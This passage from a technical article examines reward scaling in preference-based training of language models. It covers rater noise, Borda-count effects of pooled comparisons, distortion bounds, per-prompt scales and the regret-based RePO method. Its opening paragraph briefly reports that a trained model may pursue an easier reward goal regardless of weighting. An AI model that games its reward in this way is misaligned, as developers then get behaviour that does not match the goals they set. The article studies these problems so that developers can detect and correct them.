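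Since rescaling a reward no longer has any effect, the developer has to set its importance by weighting its standardized score. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that this doesn't always work when one goal is much easier than another, because the model may pursue the easy goal whatever the weights are. It worked better to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one. For example, a response can earn points for being short only if it is also correct.

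The total reward can rise while one of its parts falls, as happened with the translations, so it can hide a bad combination of rewards. Plotting each reward separately reveals this, as long as researchers also use a measure from outside training to check whether the rewards themselves are sound.

### Raters who differ in noise and intensity

Comparisons usually come from many raters. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a scale-heterogeneity model, in which all raters share one reward function but each type of rater x multiplies it by a scale σ(x). The probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

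1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) × (r₁ − r₂))).

Each type of rater thus has its own β. Suppose experts choose the better of two responses 88 percent of the time and novices 62 percent. Their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the experts' β is about four times the novices'. As before, doubling both β values and halving the reward gap would fit the data equally well.

Liu, Lu and Sun resolve this by assuming that part of the scale function is known. If σ(x) is 1 plus an unknown adjustment for novices, the experts' scale is fixed at 1, which makes an expert's noise the unit of reward. The reward gap is then 2 and the adjustment is −0.75. The method alternates between improving its estimates of the rewards and its estimates of the scales.

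They interpret σ as rationality, but the comparisons are also consistent with σ measuring how much a rater cares about the responses. If novices choose less consistently because they make more mistakes, a correct account of their preferences should enlarge the gaps between responses that their choices imply. But enlarging those gaps would overstate novices' interests if their choices are less consistent because the responses matter less to them.

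The model also allows σ to be negative, which represents non-expert or adversarial behaviour. This can help with raters who answer carelessly or maliciously. But if a group of raters has the opposite taste, the fitted model treats their choice of response B as evidence that A is better. A developer should therefore be suspicious if the negative scales belong mostly to one nationality or age group.

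### Pooled comparisons become a Borda count

Standard training ignores these differences and fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) observed that the fitted rewards then rank responses by Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that a response wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this as a voting rule that developers adopt implicitly, even if they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

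The best-fitting rewards make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all responses are compared with responses from the same pool, a higher reward also means a higher predicted win rate. The rewards must therefore rank the responses by their actual win rates, even if no single reward function describes the raters.

Win rates can favour a response with lower average utility. Suppose 40 percent of users give response A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 60 percent give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.4. All users choose with a β of 5. The first group picks A 99 percent of the time and the second picks B 88 percent of the time, so B wins 53 percent of all comparisons. The trained reward model ranks B first, although the average utility is 0.40 for A and 0.24 for B. The first group's preference is 2.5 times as strong as the second's, but the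 rate at which it picks its preferred response is only 1.3 times as far above 50 percent, because a choice probability can't exceed 100 percent.

This comparison of averages assumes that both groups have the same β. If the second group's β were 2, the same choices would imply that B has a utility of 1 for that group. B's average utility would then be 0.60, and the trained ranking would be right. The pooled comparisons are identical in both cases.

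As with any Borda count, the ranking can change when the set of alternatives changes. A developer can test for this by refitting the reward model with the same raters but a different mix of response pairs. If a single Bradley–Terry model described everyone, the ranking would stay the same apart from sampling error. Computing win rates separately for different groups of users can also reveal a strong minority preference that the pooled win rate hides.

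### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can achieve as little as half the possible average utility. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β, so their users already share a scale.

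If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users, when there are many possible responses. Without a penalty or limit on changes to the language model, the distortion of standard training is at most D².

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for standard training (D²) |
|---|---|---|
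| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as users become more reliable, because it is their mistakes that reveal how strongly they feel.

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every response wins half its comparisons against every other. Suppose β is 5. About 2.5 percent of users assign utility 1 to one special response and 0 to every other. The rest assign 0 to the special response and 0.01 to every other. The small group's strong preference exactly offsets the large group's weak one. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons can't be used to identify it.

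Standard training can do much worse when it has to keep the model close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three responses, a, b and c, and runs roughly like this for a β of 10. Nearly all users give a utility of 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while 2 in 10,000 give 1 to b and 0 to the others. Almost every comparison involves c, which beats both a and b almost every time. The few users who prefer b make it beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on changes keeps it that way, training favors b over a, although a has 500 times the average utility.

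This case is deliberately extreme, because c has to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. But the underlying mistake is plausible, because the reward model may learn from comparisons that include responses the trained language model will rarely write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

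An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy within the permitted distance from the starting model. It does this without fitting a reward function. Its distortion never exceeds D, with or without the distance limit. It can't recover strengths of preference that the comparisons don't contain, but it avoids the additional loss from fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices.

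The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that also fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, in this case between pairs of anonymous answers from language models. Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top model could, in the worst case, be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. They are also concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, since the results depend on which models it pairs.

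Disagreement can also guide the choice between finished responses. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate response by applying the cautious average that Hahami and colleagues studied to different users' satisfaction. Adding a constant to every rating leaves the penalty for disagreement unchanged, which Zou and colleagues call useful because reward models often determine rewards only up to an affine transformation. But such a transformation can also multiply the ratings, which can change which response scores highest under this formula. Zou and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which gives the same ranking at any scale.

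### Fitting a scale for each prompt

Noise varies between prompts as well as between people. Raters may agree about a factual question but not about a vague request for a poem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* gives each prompt a scale q and sets a margin for the reward gap based on how strongly raters say they prefer a response. In one version, training divides the gap by q and then subtracts the margin, so if the margin is 1 and q is 2, the gap has to exceed 2. In the other version, training subtracts the margin before dividing by q, so the gap has to exceed only 1, but the loss responds less sharply when the gap falls short.

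Known margins can determine q when a prompt has suitable comparisons among several responses, but most prompts in the training data have only one pair. The method therefore pools information across prompts. It divides them into five groups and trains five trial models, each on four of the groups. A small network then learns from each model's errors on the remaining group to predict q from a prompt's content. The method limits q to between 0.5 and 2, so no prompt's scale can be more than four times another's. It sets the overall scale by requiring q to have a geometric mean of 1 across the training prompts.

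The fitted q may reflect the difficulty of the task or other errors in the trial models, as well as the raters' noise. Response length can also distort it, because the method's implicit reward adds up contributions from every word. The paper shows that two prompts with the same margins and average response length can get different scales just because the lengths vary more for one of them. This would show up as a correlation between q and the spread of response lengths. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length removes the effect in the case the paper analyses.

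The version with this correction beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 68 and 65 percent of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. Its responses were also shorter on average. But the two methods differed in their prompt scales, margins, and treatment of length, so these win rates don't show how much the scales contributed.

### A regret-based method that still needs a scale

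Kim and colleagues propose that raters judge a step in a solution by regret, much as Knox and colleagues did for robots. A rater who reads half a proof asks where it is heading and what the writer could have done instead. The regret of a step is the value of proceeding in the best way from that point, minus the value of taking the step and continuing as its writer would. Kim and colleagues derive the formula

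regret = −α × (log(best policy's probability / starting probability) − D),

where D measures how far the writer's later steps depart from the best policy. Their method, RePO, trains the language model to assign less regret to the solutions that raters prefer.

They say that the framework permits analysis "without committing to a specific reward scale". This is true of added constants, which cancel out when regret is calculated. The cancellation helps when comparing unfinished solutions, because the constant can differ from one point to another and would otherwise affect the comparison.

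Unlike adding a constant to the rewards, multiplying every reward and α by ten changes the method's predictions. The best policy stays the same, but every regret also becomes ten times as large. RePO converts differences in regret into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a difference that gave a 55 percent probability of agreement would now give 88 percent. The method needs α to connect probabilities with regrets and an assumption about noise to connect regrets with choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on maximizing reward need conventions for both the added constant and α, but using regret removes the need only for the first.

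They also discuss fixing the reward for answering "I don't know" at 0, with correct answers above it and wrong ones below. This again sets a zero but not a scale. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If a wrong answer earns −3, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. The size of these rewards relative to α still determines how strongly training pushes the model towards the better choice.

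Kim and colleagues set the coefficient that plays the role of α to 1 for RePO and 0.1 for direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares responses, a model with four billion parameters won 55 percent of the time after RePO and 33 percent after direct preference optimization, after correcting for response length. RePO also did better on most of the mathematics tests, but for those tests the researchers searched for good settings only for RePO and its variant, and gave these two methods a learning rate ten times that of the others. The experiments suggest that RePO is competitive, but they don't test whether it works without a scale. A direct test would use RePO to train models on the same comparisons with several values of α. If the responses changed substantially with α, a developer who copied the coefficient from another method could get a model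 that had moved much too far from its starting version, or hardly at all.
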